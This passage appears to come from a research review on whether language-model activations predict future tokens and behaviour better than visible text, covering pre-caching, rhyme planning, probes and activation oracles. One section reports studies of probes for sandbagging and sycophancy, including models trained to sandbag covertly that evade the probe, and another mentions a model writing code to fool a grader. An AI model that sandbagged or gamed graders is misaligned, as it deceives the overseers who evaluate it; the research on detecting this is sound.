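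Wu and colleagues also fine-tuned eight Pythia models, with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The gap grew with model size from 70 million parameters upwards. The myopic models started from ordinary trained weights, so they may have kept some pre-caching, and the 64-token length of the passages limits long-range preparation. They concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do and that pre-caching matters more in larger ones.

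These results are now mainly of historical interest because even the largest model tested is small by current standards. Later work has tested larger models and also changed the network's design to see whether the two jobs conflict.

### Giving the two jobs separate streams

In an ordinary transformer, the same hidden state helps predict the next token and supplies the keys and values that later positions read. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) argue that these two jobs compete. They split the gradient into the same two terms as Wu and colleagues, but give each term its own stream of computation instead of deleting one.

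The network processes an extra learned token after every input token, and only predictions made at the extra tokens count towards the training loss. The input tokens' keys and values stay in the cache, while those of the extra tokens are dropped from it after a short window, usually 64 tokens. The input stream can then specialise in storing information and the extra stream in predicting. The split is incomplete because each extra token attends to the input token before it, so the input stream still contributes to the immediate prediction.

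An extra token also adds computation, which could help on its own. One control therefore adds the same step but uses the extra token for both jobs. Another keeps the keys and values of both tokens, which doubles the memory. The table gives the loss on held-out text after training on 20 billion tokens.

| Parameters | Ordinary | Extra step, both jobs together | Double memory | Separate streams | Gain over the extra step |
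|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.073 | 3.065 | 0.021 |
| 131 million | 2.858 | 2.829 | 2.829 | 2.810 | 0.019 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.610 | 2.591 | 0.020 |
| 831 million | 2.537 | 2.491 | 2.495 | 2.470 | 0.021 |
| 1.678 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.411 | 2.390 | 0.020 |

The lead over the ordinary model widens with size, from 0.042 to 0.068, and Monea and colleagues suggest that it should keep growing. But the best estimate of what separation itself contributes, shown in the last column, stays at about 0.02, so the widening comes from benefits that the extra step provides without separation. Each figure comes from a single training run, although three repeated runs at 131 million parameters, with half the training data, gave the same ranking.

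To check whether the model relies on what it stores, they also restricted the long-term cache to the most recent 64 tokens after training. The loss rose 1.4 to 2.2 times as much with separate streams as with the extra step alone, so the separated model was making more use of information stored further back.

Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, tested a stricter version with one billion parameters, in which the prediction stream leaves no keys or values. The two papers share three authors, so this isn't an independent replication. With the same number of training tokens, the stricter version's loss was 0.028 lower than an ordinary model's. But training it takes about 1.9 times as much computation, and an ordinary model given that much computation did better by 0.006. Versions that introduced the second stream partway through training kept a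 lead of 0.005 to 0.009.

There is some evidence that predicting the next token competes with preparing for later ones, but this seems to hurt an ordinary model only slightly at the sizes tested. An ordinary hidden state mixes information for the next token with information for later ones, so a probe that predicts a word several tokens ahead could be using either.

### Changing a planned rhyme

Intervening on a trained model tests more directly whether its later computation uses particular information. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this while Claude 3.5 Haiku was completing rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used auxiliary networks to break the activations down into features, each of which tends to respond to a single concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the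 line break, before the model began the second line.

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". According to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, suppressing the feature for the rhyming sound produced a line ending in "jaguar". The researchers also tested 25 other poems by adding the feature for "rabbit" or "green", words the model had not planned, and the line ended in the added word 70% of the time. In the "rabbit" couplet, changing the features affected the final word only when the researchers changed them at the line break.

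Adding the "green" feature changed how the line led up to its final word, as well as the word itself. After a first line about moonlight, the model originally wrote about a peaceful night, but with the feature added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some.

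#### Planning that also helps now

Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if an internal representation causes the model both to write a particular later word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning). They tested this in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant".

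Features for "accountant" were active at "is". Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had correctly chosen it before, and multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely where the models had been wrong. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a", the more common choice. The largest model usually chose "an" correctly, while the two smallest always chose "a". On couplets, Qwen3 models often identified the rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

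The "accountant" feature could be a breadcrumb by Wu and colleagues' definitions, because it helps choose the next word and then the word after that. Backward planning requires a later word to influence the choice of the next one, whereas the clearest cases of pre-caching are features that don't help with the next word at all. So evidence for planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense isn't necessarily evidence for pre-caching.

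### Readable at the line break but rarely used

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) ran probes and interventions on 14 open models of up to 70 billion parameters from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

The first test used ordinary text as a control. The largest model in each family continued passages from the Pile, and linear probes predicted its output at various distances ahead. Accuracy fell steadily with distance. At eight tokens ahead, accuracy at every layer of all three models overlapped with that of a unigram baseline, which uses only how common each token is.

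Ma and Rui conclude that hidden states don't generally contain information about distant words. Their evidence is limited, because a probe that scores every entry in Gemma-3-27B's vocabulary has about 1.4 billion weights, and the 1,000 training passages probably supplied only about 100,000 positions. A probe with more data or fewer weights might have found such information at a distance of eight tokens.

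They then gave the models the first lines of 1,200 couplets and trained probes to predict the rhyming word that each model would write at the end of the second line. This word came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than earlier probes had predicted the token eight positions ahead in ordinary text. The line-break probes also did better than probes at the first word of the new line. This difference grew with model size, and in Gemma-3 it rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion.

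The comparison with ordinary text, however, doesn't test whether the activations predict the model's rhyme better than the input does. If the first line ends in "fright", that word already narrows the ending to words like "night" and "light", so a fair text baseline would use it to predict the rhyme.

#### Swapping the hidden states

To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts that differ in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the "fright" prompt but replaced the hidden state at one position with the one from the "fear" prompt, a method called activation patching. If the second line then ended in a word like "appear", the state from the "fear" prompt had carried rhyme information that the model used.

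The table shows how often the new rhyme appeared when the hidden states of all layers at one position were replaced. Each percentage comes from five prompt pairs with 20 samples each. The probe column shows whether the line break was clearly more informative than the first word of the new line.

| Models | Probe finds more at the line break | New rhyme after changing the last word | New rhyme after changing the line break |
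|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 to 8 billion | Not clearly | 1–53% | 2–7% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | Yes | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3, 1 to 12 billion | Yes | 37–90% | 0–1% |
| Gemma-3, 27 billion | Yes | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3, 1 to 8 billion | Not clearly | 59–87% | 0–2% |
| Llama-3, 70 billion | Yes | 75% | 2% |

(The remaining model, Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, had 63% for the last word and 7% for the line break.)

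Only Gemma-3-27B passed the intervention test at the line break. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe could decode the rhyme there, but replacing the state never changed the ending. Ma and Rui suggest that attention may copy information about the rhyme to the line break without any later step using it. Such information would be neither pre-caching nor a breadcrumb, because both require later positions to use the information.

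In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the last word's hidden state worked in the early layers but largely stopped working around layer 30 of 62, just as replacing the line break's hidden state began to work. The effect peaked at 63% at layer 33, with an interval from 48% to 78%.

They traced most of this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. To isolate those heads, they recorded each head's output at the line break when only the last word's state had changed, then inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time. Doing the same with randomly chosen heads had no effect.

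Size alone doesn't seem to explain which models use the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026), by Maar and colleagues, reports that steering at the line break can change the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B, a smaller model from the previous generation. In that model, a feature for words that rhyme with "night" is active at the line break after the first line but not at the one after the second, when the model no longer needs a rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't respond to the line break this way.

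### What an intervention can and can't settle

Interventions revealed a difference between Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B that the probes did not detect. But a failed intervention doesn't prove that a model doesn't use the information. When Ma and Rui changed the state at the line break, the original last word and its rhyme were still in the context. A model might normally use both the state and the last word, and follow the last word when they conflict.

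A successful intervention can also be misleading because it puts the model in a state it might never reach on its own, for example by multiplying a feature by five. Similarly, the transplants in *Future Lens* show that GPT-J-6B can use a hidden state in a new prompt, but it may not use that state the same way in the original one. Ma and Rui ask whether Gemma-3-27B reads the rhyme from the line break in normal use or only responds to it after patching. The handoff around layer 30 makes normal use more likely. A more direct test would block the five heads during an ordinary run and check whether the model still rhymes.

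Patching also doesn't show why a network learned to store something. Gemma's behaviour looks like pre-caching, because the rhyme probably helps little in predicting the first word of the new line, which may just be "and". Confirming this would require a training experiment, such as checking whether a myopic version of the model still moves the rhyme to the line break.

Interventions also don't show whether activations predict better than text. Changing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt changes the rhyme too, and someone who reads the prompt can guess the new rhyme without seeing the activations. The state at Gemma's line break can therefore help cause the rhyme without predicting it better than the word "fright" does.

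## Do activations predict answers and behaviour better than the visible text does?

Probes on activations often predict a model's answer or behaviour well before it appears in the text. Most studies that report this compare the probes with chance or with simple text classifiers. One large test against a strong text reader found no benefit from reading activations, but it used an unusual target and did not train a probe.

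### Forecasts compared only with chance

*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the hidden states at the end of a prompt predict six properties of the response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the animal the model introduces into a story, the option it picks in a multiple-choice question, whether that option is correct, and whether the response agrees with true statements and rejects false ones. The main experiments used greedy decoding and eight open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: four base models and an instruction-tuned version of each from the same developers.

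The probes were neural networks with one hidden layer. For the instruction-tuned models, the predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual ones. On the other four targets, the probes clearly beat random guessing. Probes trained on one collection of prompts also worked on another, though less accurately. The researchers left out responses that named the animal in the first two words or began a sentence with the chosen option, so the probes had to do more than predict the next token.

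Random guessing was the only baseline for these results, and a reader who sees only the text could probably predict several of the targets well. In one multiple-choice question, Sammy wants to go where the people are, and the options are a race track, populated areas, the desert, an apartment and a roadblock. Anyone who can answer the question can predict the model's choice whenever the model is right. Response length is also partly predictable from the text, since a request to explain why oceans matter usually gets a longer response than a request for a capital city.

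The data also included responses cut off shortly before the animal or the chosen option appeared. For a fair comparison on those examples, the text reader would need the response so far as well as the prompt.

Dong and colleagues compared the probes with the models' own estimates by asking each model to state its answer's length before giving the answer. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the real lengths, and most instruction-tuned models' estimates were only slightly better. The probes predicted length much better, but they were trained on many labelled examples, while the models were given a few at most.

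On two tasks, the probes' accuracy was high at the start of the response, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The text only gets longer as the model writes, so a reader with unlimited ability would not lose information partway through. The dip suggests that, in the middle of the response, the latest hidden state contains the information in a less usable form, or that the information remains at earlier positions.

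#### Edits up to 25 steps ahead

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) tried to forecast much further ahead. They studied coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read files, edit code and run tests over many steps. The agents were based on the open models Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2 and ran on 1,231 tasks from the benchmarks SWE-Bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

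Linear probes on a hidden state predicted four properties of the program the agent was working on: whether it parses, whether it passes the benchmark's tests, whether it fails fewer tests than at the start, and whether it breaks a test that used to pass. The data split kept all runs of the same task together. The best AUROC for predicting whether the current program passes the tests was 0.83.

The researchers then trained separate probes to predict the program's state a given number of steps later. For Laguna, they report these approximate AUROCs for passing the tests:

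| Steps ahead | SWE-Bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

Silva and colleagues conclude that the agents represent the results of edits up to about 25 steps before making them. They define such a representation as independent of the tokens the agent has written or will write. But their controls, chance and shuffled labels, don't test whether the text would predict the same thing.

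The way the steps are labelled causes part of the difficulty. Each label applies until the next edit, and the median run has only two edits. The program 25 steps later may therefore already exist, in which case the probe isn't predicting a future edit.

The labels also depend on whether the agent has edited anything yet. Before the first edit, the label for failing fewer tests than at the start is always 0, because the program hasn't changed. The label for passing the tests is also 0 at the start, because the tasks begin with a program that fails some of them.

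If half of all positions came before the first edit, and half of the later positions had a passing program, a rule that checks only whether the agent has made an edit would have an AUROC of 0.83, the same as the best probe. These proportions are invented, but they show how well a trivial feature of the text could do.

The forecasting test also leaves out the last 50 steps of each run, so a 60-step run contributes only its first ten. At that stage, the step number and the task description may already be good predictors of whether the agent will have a working program 25 steps later. A fair baseline would use both, plus the edits so far and the latest test results, all of which have appeared in the model's input.

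### Forecasts compared with a text reader

On three-line contexts in Mendi and Bent's group-conversation study, the probe beat TF-IDF by only 0.033 before reasoning. That lead is about the same as the reported spread in the probe's score (±0.034) and smaller than the spread in TF-IDF's score (±0.053). The probe also had a modest advantage before reasoning on full conversations, but a probe trained on the three-line contexts scored near chance on full conversations.

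Mendi and Bent also fine-tuned the model to give its decision immediately, without reasoning. A probe at the end of the prompt then scored 0.997, compared with 0.621 for the text baseline. Here, as with the near-perfect score after reasoning, the probe is applied just before the model outputs its decision, so it may only be detecting the next word. The comparison made before reasoning is a better test of forecasting, and there the text baseline scores nearly as well as the probe.

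#### The distribution of final answers

A model that samples its words could reach several answers from the same point in its reasoning. Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025, *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*) tested whether a hidden state predicts how likely each answer is.

The study measured the true probabilities with Forking Paths Analysis. At each token of a response, this method substitutes the most probable alternatives, samples many continuations from each, and records the final answers. Weighting the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them gives the outcome distribution, $o_t$. Analysing one response this way can require generating millions of tokens, so a probe that could predict the distribution would save much computation.

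They trained linear probes on hidden states from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model that wrote the responses. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct as it read the same text. The score was the KL divergence between the true distribution and the predicted one, $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(o_t \,\|\, p) = \sum_a o_t(a) \ln \frac{o_t(a)}{p(a)}$$

Each score is the predictor's log loss minus the lowest loss that sampling allows, so a perfect prediction scores 0. At layer 8, the probe on Llama scored 0.11 and the probe on Gemma 0.19. Giving every answer the same probability scored 1.53. For scale, predicting 50–50 when the true probabilities are 70–30 scores 0.08, about the difference between the two probes.

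Gemma is a much stronger text reader than a classifier based on word counts. Zur and colleagues take the result as evidence that Llama's activations may contain information about its future answers beyond what the text provides. However, Gemma's probe could also have done worse because Gemma is the smaller model, or because its hidden states have 2,304 numbers compared with Llama's 3,072.

The test also covered only ten maths questions, and the researchers held out token positions rather than whole questions. Neighbouring positions in a response often have almost the same outcome distribution, so a probe can do well by detecting roughly how far the response has progressed. The result therefore doesn't show that the probe would work on a new question.

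One of their examples shows how informative the text can be. A book sells for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the profit or loss if it sells for 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model concludes there is a 3% loss. Its outcome distribution changes sharply when it writes that it will "calculate the loss". Adding a vector to the activations could often steer the model towards the correct answer before the word "loss", but almost never afterwards. A person reading the response would see the same turning point.

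#### Which steps the answer depends on

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026) compares how well a probe and a wider range of text readers predict whether each step in a chain of thought is important. A step is important if the model cannot reach the correct answer without it. The researchers tested five reasoning models on two collections of maths problems.

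The probe used the average of the activations at the step's own tokens, so it had no information from later steps. It was right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same probe's accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower when the model was given only the step, without the question or the earlier reasoning.

The full-context probe scored higher than all the text baselines, which were TF-IDF, sentence embeddings, a fine-tuned ModernBERT network, and Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as an untrained judge. Gemini was right at most 60% of the time, even with the full context.

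Gemini's score is weak evidence that the text lacks the information. In a related test, the researchers removed steps one by one, keeping each removal only if the model could still reach the answer. Using Gemini to choose and rank the steps left more of them than removing steps in random order, for every model and dataset. (The random version also tried removing every step, which gave it some advantage.)

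ModernBERT is a stronger baseline because it was trained on labelled examples and one version could read the full context. But it is far smaller than most of the reasoning models, so it may just be worse at mathematics. Nikankin and colleagues also found that probes on other reasoning models' activations predicted the labels about as well as probes on the model's own activations. Those other models read the same text, so a model that reads the text and is good enough at mathematics can probably match the original probe.

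The labels also favour the activations, because the researchers labelled steps as important partly by measuring how strongly each step influenced later ones inside the model. They report a control with other labels to check for this circularity.

### When the behaviour shows in the text

A probe can also score well because the text states or strongly suggests the behaviour. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, a 2026 ICML paper, tested this with probes that monitor for sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability), sycophancy and bias.

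The evidence a probe detects can be in the system prompt or the chain of thought. For example, if the system prompt tells a model to answer badly on purpose, a probe can detect sandbagging by detecting that instruction. When the researchers filtered out tokens that gave the behaviour away, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. Such filtering is already standard in tests of monitors that read only a model's output.

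The researchers also trained models, known as "model organisms", to show a behaviour without mentioning it in their output. On these models, the AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test. For sandbagging it was 0.51, compared with 0.89.

Reading activations would be most valuable in these cases, because the text contains little evidence of sandbagging. But the sandbagging probe did no better than guessing. A high score on ordinary examples is therefore poor evidence that a probe will work when the text gives no clue. The activations may still contain a sign of sandbagging that another probe could find.

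These probes detect behaviour rather than forecast it, but probes that forecast behaviour have the same problem. If a user writes "I'm pretty sure the answer is B", a probe that predicts a sycophantic answer may be detecting only the user's hint. Comparing the probe with a text baseline that has access to the hint would reveal this.

### Predicting the effect of an edited prompt

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used a much stronger text reader. They tested three tools that turn activations into something a person or another model can read, by checking whether a language model could predict another model's behaviour better with the tools than without them.

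#### How CHIVE finds behaviours and edits

The questions came from an automated procedure called CHIVE, short for "Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits". It has four stages:

1. The model under study (the target model) answers each prompt 30 times. The main evaluation started from 4,714 prompts, most of them from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots.
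2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a single response shows the behaviour.
3. An agent based on the same Claude model tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. The target model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and a separate model applies the yes-or-no question to every response.
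4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation of the behaviour, and the researchers keep only the investigations with high scores.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range for the function's output. It gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, but the function returns values from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the parameters to "a" and "b", only 1 of 30 responses contained the mistake. The names "max" and "min" had apparently caused the error.

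Each experiment becomes a claim that a particular edit changes how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. To avoid borderline cases, Karvonen and colleagues kept only true claims where the frequency changed by at least 50 points and false claims where it changed by at most 15. They also removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits whose effect they couldn't reproduce, and edits that changed several things at once. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

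The false claims aren't easy to dismiss, because each one describes an edit that the agent had thought worth testing.

#### The transcript-only predictor and the three tools

The main predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and a claim, then gave a probability that the claim was true. The claim also included how often the behaviour occurred with the original prompt.

In the other conditions, the predictor could also call one of three tools up to five times:

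- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into features, each with a short description of what it tends to respond to.

Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because they had helped in earlier tests on models trained to hide an unusual behaviour. They repeated the Gemma experiment with two other predictors to check that the result did not depend on Claude.

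| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool raised the AUROC of any predictor, and two tools made Gemini considerably worse. The tools didn't help with the claims about Qwen3-8B either. Changing the number of calls or the number of token positions per call made almost no difference for Opus. Across these settings, the effect of a tool ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 try overnight to improve the prompts and settings, without success.

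#### Why the tools did not help

Depending on the tool, the tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer for 8% to 16% of claims, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions misled Opus, the predictor. A user asked about goals on the streaming site Twitch without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", the default setting of an unrelated tool in its prompt. From the transcript alone, Opus gave a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would change Gemma's behaviour, which it did. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus concluded that Gemma had chosen "xqc" because the streamer was famous and lowered its estimate to 0.32.

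Karvonen and colleagues' main explanation is that the tools' outputs describe the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour but almost never identify one as the cause of the other. The autoencoder's output stated the cause for only three of 479 sampled true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues had an AUROC of 0.60 by themselves, but adding them to the transcript-only forecast raised its AUROC by only 0.001, so the transcript already provided almost all the useful information in them.

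They also examined a common defence of such tools, that the tools suggest explanations nobody would otherwise think of. They took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had helped explain a behaviour, and gave older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In every case, the published explanation was among the models' first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts.

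#### How far the result extends

Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor change the prompt or the activations, because that would be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how accurate the best possible read-only predictor would be, since some edits may have effects that can't be predicted without making those edits.

Most of the behaviours were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in stories. On the Alignment Science Blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic uses similar tools to study more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. The tools might work better on this behaviour because the model may represent it more distinctly. But the researchers find the failure on simple cases discouraging, and say that causal claims based on these tools should count only as suggestive evidence until the tools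 do better.

The test also differs from the forecasts earlier in this section in two ways. Its text reader is given the response as well as the prompt, so it isn't strictly an input-level baseline. And the predictor must predict what the model would do with an edited prompt, while the activations come from the original prompt and needn't contain the result of running the edited one. The tools could therefore fail here even if the same activations predicted the model's next paragraph very well.

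### When an activation oracle paraphrases the text

An activation oracle can also appear to read a model's internal state when it is only recovering nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls this text inversion. Oracles train mostly on predicting the tokens near an activation, so they can answer a question by decoding and paraphrasing those tokens.

For example, the researchers asked an oracle why a reasoning model had abandoned a line of thought. The oracle did better on this task than on their others. But when they edited the text, they found that its correct answers mostly repeated keywords near the position it was reading, which a predictor could do from those words without activations.

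The researchers then chose three tasks on which paraphrasing couldn't help. In the first, the oracle had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote any of it. The oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In the second, it had to recognise reasoning that was influenced by the user's preference but never mentioned the user. In the third, it had to identify what was confusing a model working on a puzzle with missing information. The oracle performed at or near chance on all three.

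The arithmetic task does test forecasting, but the oracle may have failed either because the model hadn't yet worked out the answer or because it had done so in a form that the oracle can't read. Training a probe to predict the answer from activations at the same positions would help to distinguish these explanations.

An oracle is a capable language model, so it can also answer from its own knowledge. The researchers recommend rerunning every test without the activations to show how much the oracle can do from the question alone. Oracles did show some ability to detect small changes that the researchers had made directly to the activations. They did so before the changes affected the text, so the text couldn't have provided the answer.

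### Baseline, target or reading method?

The studies differ in their baselines, their targets and how they read the activations.

| Study | Strongest text-based comparison | How researchers read the activations | Advantage of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | None with a trained reader | Trained probe | Unknown |
| Silva and colleagues | None | Trained probe | Unknown |
| Mendi and Bent, before reasoning | TF-IDF | Trained probe | Small and uncertain |
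| Zur and colleagues | Probe on a smaller model reading the text | Trained probe | Clear, but on ten questions |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Fine-tuned ModernBERT | Trained probe | Clear |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Opus 4.8 reading the transcript | General-purpose tools | None |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in baseline strength. Dong and Silva and their colleagues show that activations predict behaviour better than chance, but a predictor that reads only the text might do just as well. On Kirin's logic questions, even TF-IDF matched the probe in comparing answers to the same question.

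Zur et al. and Nikankin et al. compared their probes with pretrained text readers, so a weak baseline can't fully explain their results. But in both studies, the text reader was smaller than most or all of the models being probed. The results are good evidence that a probe can beat a modest text reader, and much weaker evidence that it would beat one as capable as the probed model.

Some outcomes are easier to predict from the text than others. A text reader can predict the answer to an easy multiple-choice question by answering it. Predicting how a particular model will divide its probability among several answers requires knowledge of that model's tendencies, so activations can help more. CHIVE's claims are also about one model's tendencies, but they concern its behaviour on a different prompt, which removes much of the activations' advantage.

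The CHIVE result may not apply to activations in general, mainly because of how the tools read them. A trained probe learns which directions in the activations correlate with the outcome. The tools translate activations into descriptions that aren't tailored to the prediction task, so they can lose the information a probe would use. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and suggest training the tools on their data.

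Another of their experiments suggests that training might not be enough. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to judge claims about their own behaviour. A model doing this can draw on all its activations, not just a tool's description of them. Both models improved substantially, and on new claims they came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the transcript, but they did not beat it. The test is indirect, because fine-tuning a model to answer questions about itself differs from training a probe on its original activations.

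A more direct test would keep CHIVE's strong text reader, change the target to something the model does later in the same response, and measure how much a trained probe improves the reader's forecast. If the probe didn't improve it, researchers could no longer attribute the lack of improvement to edited prompts or general-purpose tools.

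## Do a model's own activations beat those of another model reading the same text?

A text classifier can predict a model's behaviour less accurately than a probe simply because it extracts less information from the text. A cross-model probe is a stronger baseline because it also uses a large language model. Researchers train one probe on the target model's activations and a second, the cross-model probe, on those of an external model reading the same text. Both probes are trained on the same labels, which record what the target model did.

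Suppose the target is Llama and the question is who wrote a little-known novel. Gemma's activations can reflect that the question is about literature, that the novel is obscure, and perhaps that Gemma can't name the author. But Gemma hasn't computed whether Llama can. If Gemma's activations predict Llama's errors at least as well as Llama's own do, the forecast needs no information specific to Llama, which counts against the specificity claim.

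Both models compute their activations from the same text, so the comparison can only test whether some information is easier to read from the target model's activations than from another capable model's. Researchers often call this advantage "privileged access" or "privileged knowledge".

### Swapping the two models

One model may still be a better reader than the other. To control for this, the researcher can swap their roles. Writing $S(A \to B)$ for the score of a probe that uses model A's activations to predict model B's behaviour, the average self-advantage is

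$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(A \to A) - S(B \to A)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[S(B \to B) - S(A \to B)\big]$$

Suppose model A's activations predict A's errors with an AUROC of 0.80, and model B's activations predict them with 0.75. If A's activations also predict B's errors better than B's own do, by 0.78 to 0.73, the average advantage of using a model's own activations is zero. A's activations then predict better because they represent the text better, not because they give privileged access to A's computation. We can't run this check with a text classifier because it has no answers of its own to predict. If a probe beats the classifier, we can't tell whether the activations represent the text better or contain information specific to the model being predicted.

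Researchers must train a new probe for each model instead of reusing one across models. When Nikankin and colleagues reused their probes for important reasoning steps, accuracy on one collection of maths problems was 77% to 81% on the model each probe was trained for, but 50% to 69% on other models' activations, even after aligning the two sets of activations. The models arrange the information differently, but the drop doesn't show that the other models lack it, because newly trained probes on those models did about as well, as noted earlier.

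### Three models and five sets of questions

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough test of this kind. It uses Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each as both target and external model. It also uses an embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, only as an external model.

Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA test factual knowledge. HotpotQA normally supplies documents with its questions, but the researchers left the documents out, so the models had to answer from memory. The other two collections, MATH and GSM1K, contain maths problems. GSM1K has about 1,000 questions, Mintaka has about 4,000, and the others have about 10,000 each. The models answered with greedy decoding.

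Each probe used the hidden state at the question's last token, before the target began its answer, to predict whether that answer would be correct. The researchers trained a logistic classifier at every fifth layer and averaged the AUROC over layers. They subtracted the best external probe's score from the score of the target's own probe.

On the full test sets, the target's own activations had little or no advantage. Activations from external models did as well for two of the three targets on factual questions and for all three on maths. The exception was Gemma on factual questions, but its activations also predicted the other models' errors well. They gave the best linear probe in seven of the nine combinations of target and factual dataset, so Gemma's advantage could just mean that its activations represent the text better.

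### Questions on which the models disagree

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the full test sets hid a real difference. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the maths questions. An external probe can therefore do well by detecting whether the model it reads will answer correctly.

Suppose Gemma and Llama each answer half the questions correctly, and are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. A probe that perfectly detects when Gemma is right would predict when Llama is right with an AUROC of 0.80, although it has no information specific to Llama. A probe on Llama's own activations might detect a sign of Llama's success and still score no higher.

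To remove this shortcut, the researchers also tested the probes on just the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This disagreement subset contained 14% to 30% of the questions, depending on the dataset and the pair of models. The researchers had trained the probes on all questions and did not retrain them on the subset. The table shows why they didn't, using the example of an external probe that detects only whether the external model will succeed.

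| Target's answer | External model's answer | In the subset? | Forecast for the target after training on all questions | Forecast after retraining on the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | Right | |
| Wrong | Wrong | No | Wrong | |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | Right | Wrong |

Within the subset, the target is right exactly when the external model is wrong. A retrained probe could therefore learn to predict every case correctly by reversing the external model's signal, again without any information specific to the target.

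The next table gives the AUROC advantage of the target's own activations. The figures come from a follow-up that added a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as an external reader for the other targets.

| Target | Questions | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | All | +0.017 | +0.018 | +0.021 |
| | Disagreements | +0.023 | +0.034 | +0.025 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All | +0.002 | 0.000 | −0.012 |
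| | Disagreements | +0.032 | +0.018 | +0.020 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | All | −0.005 | −0.010 | −0.007 |
| | Disagreements | +0.016 | +0.015 | +0.015 |
| Qwen3-32B | All | −0.014 | −0.010 | −0.006 |
| | Disagreements | 0.000 | +0.022 | +0.015 |

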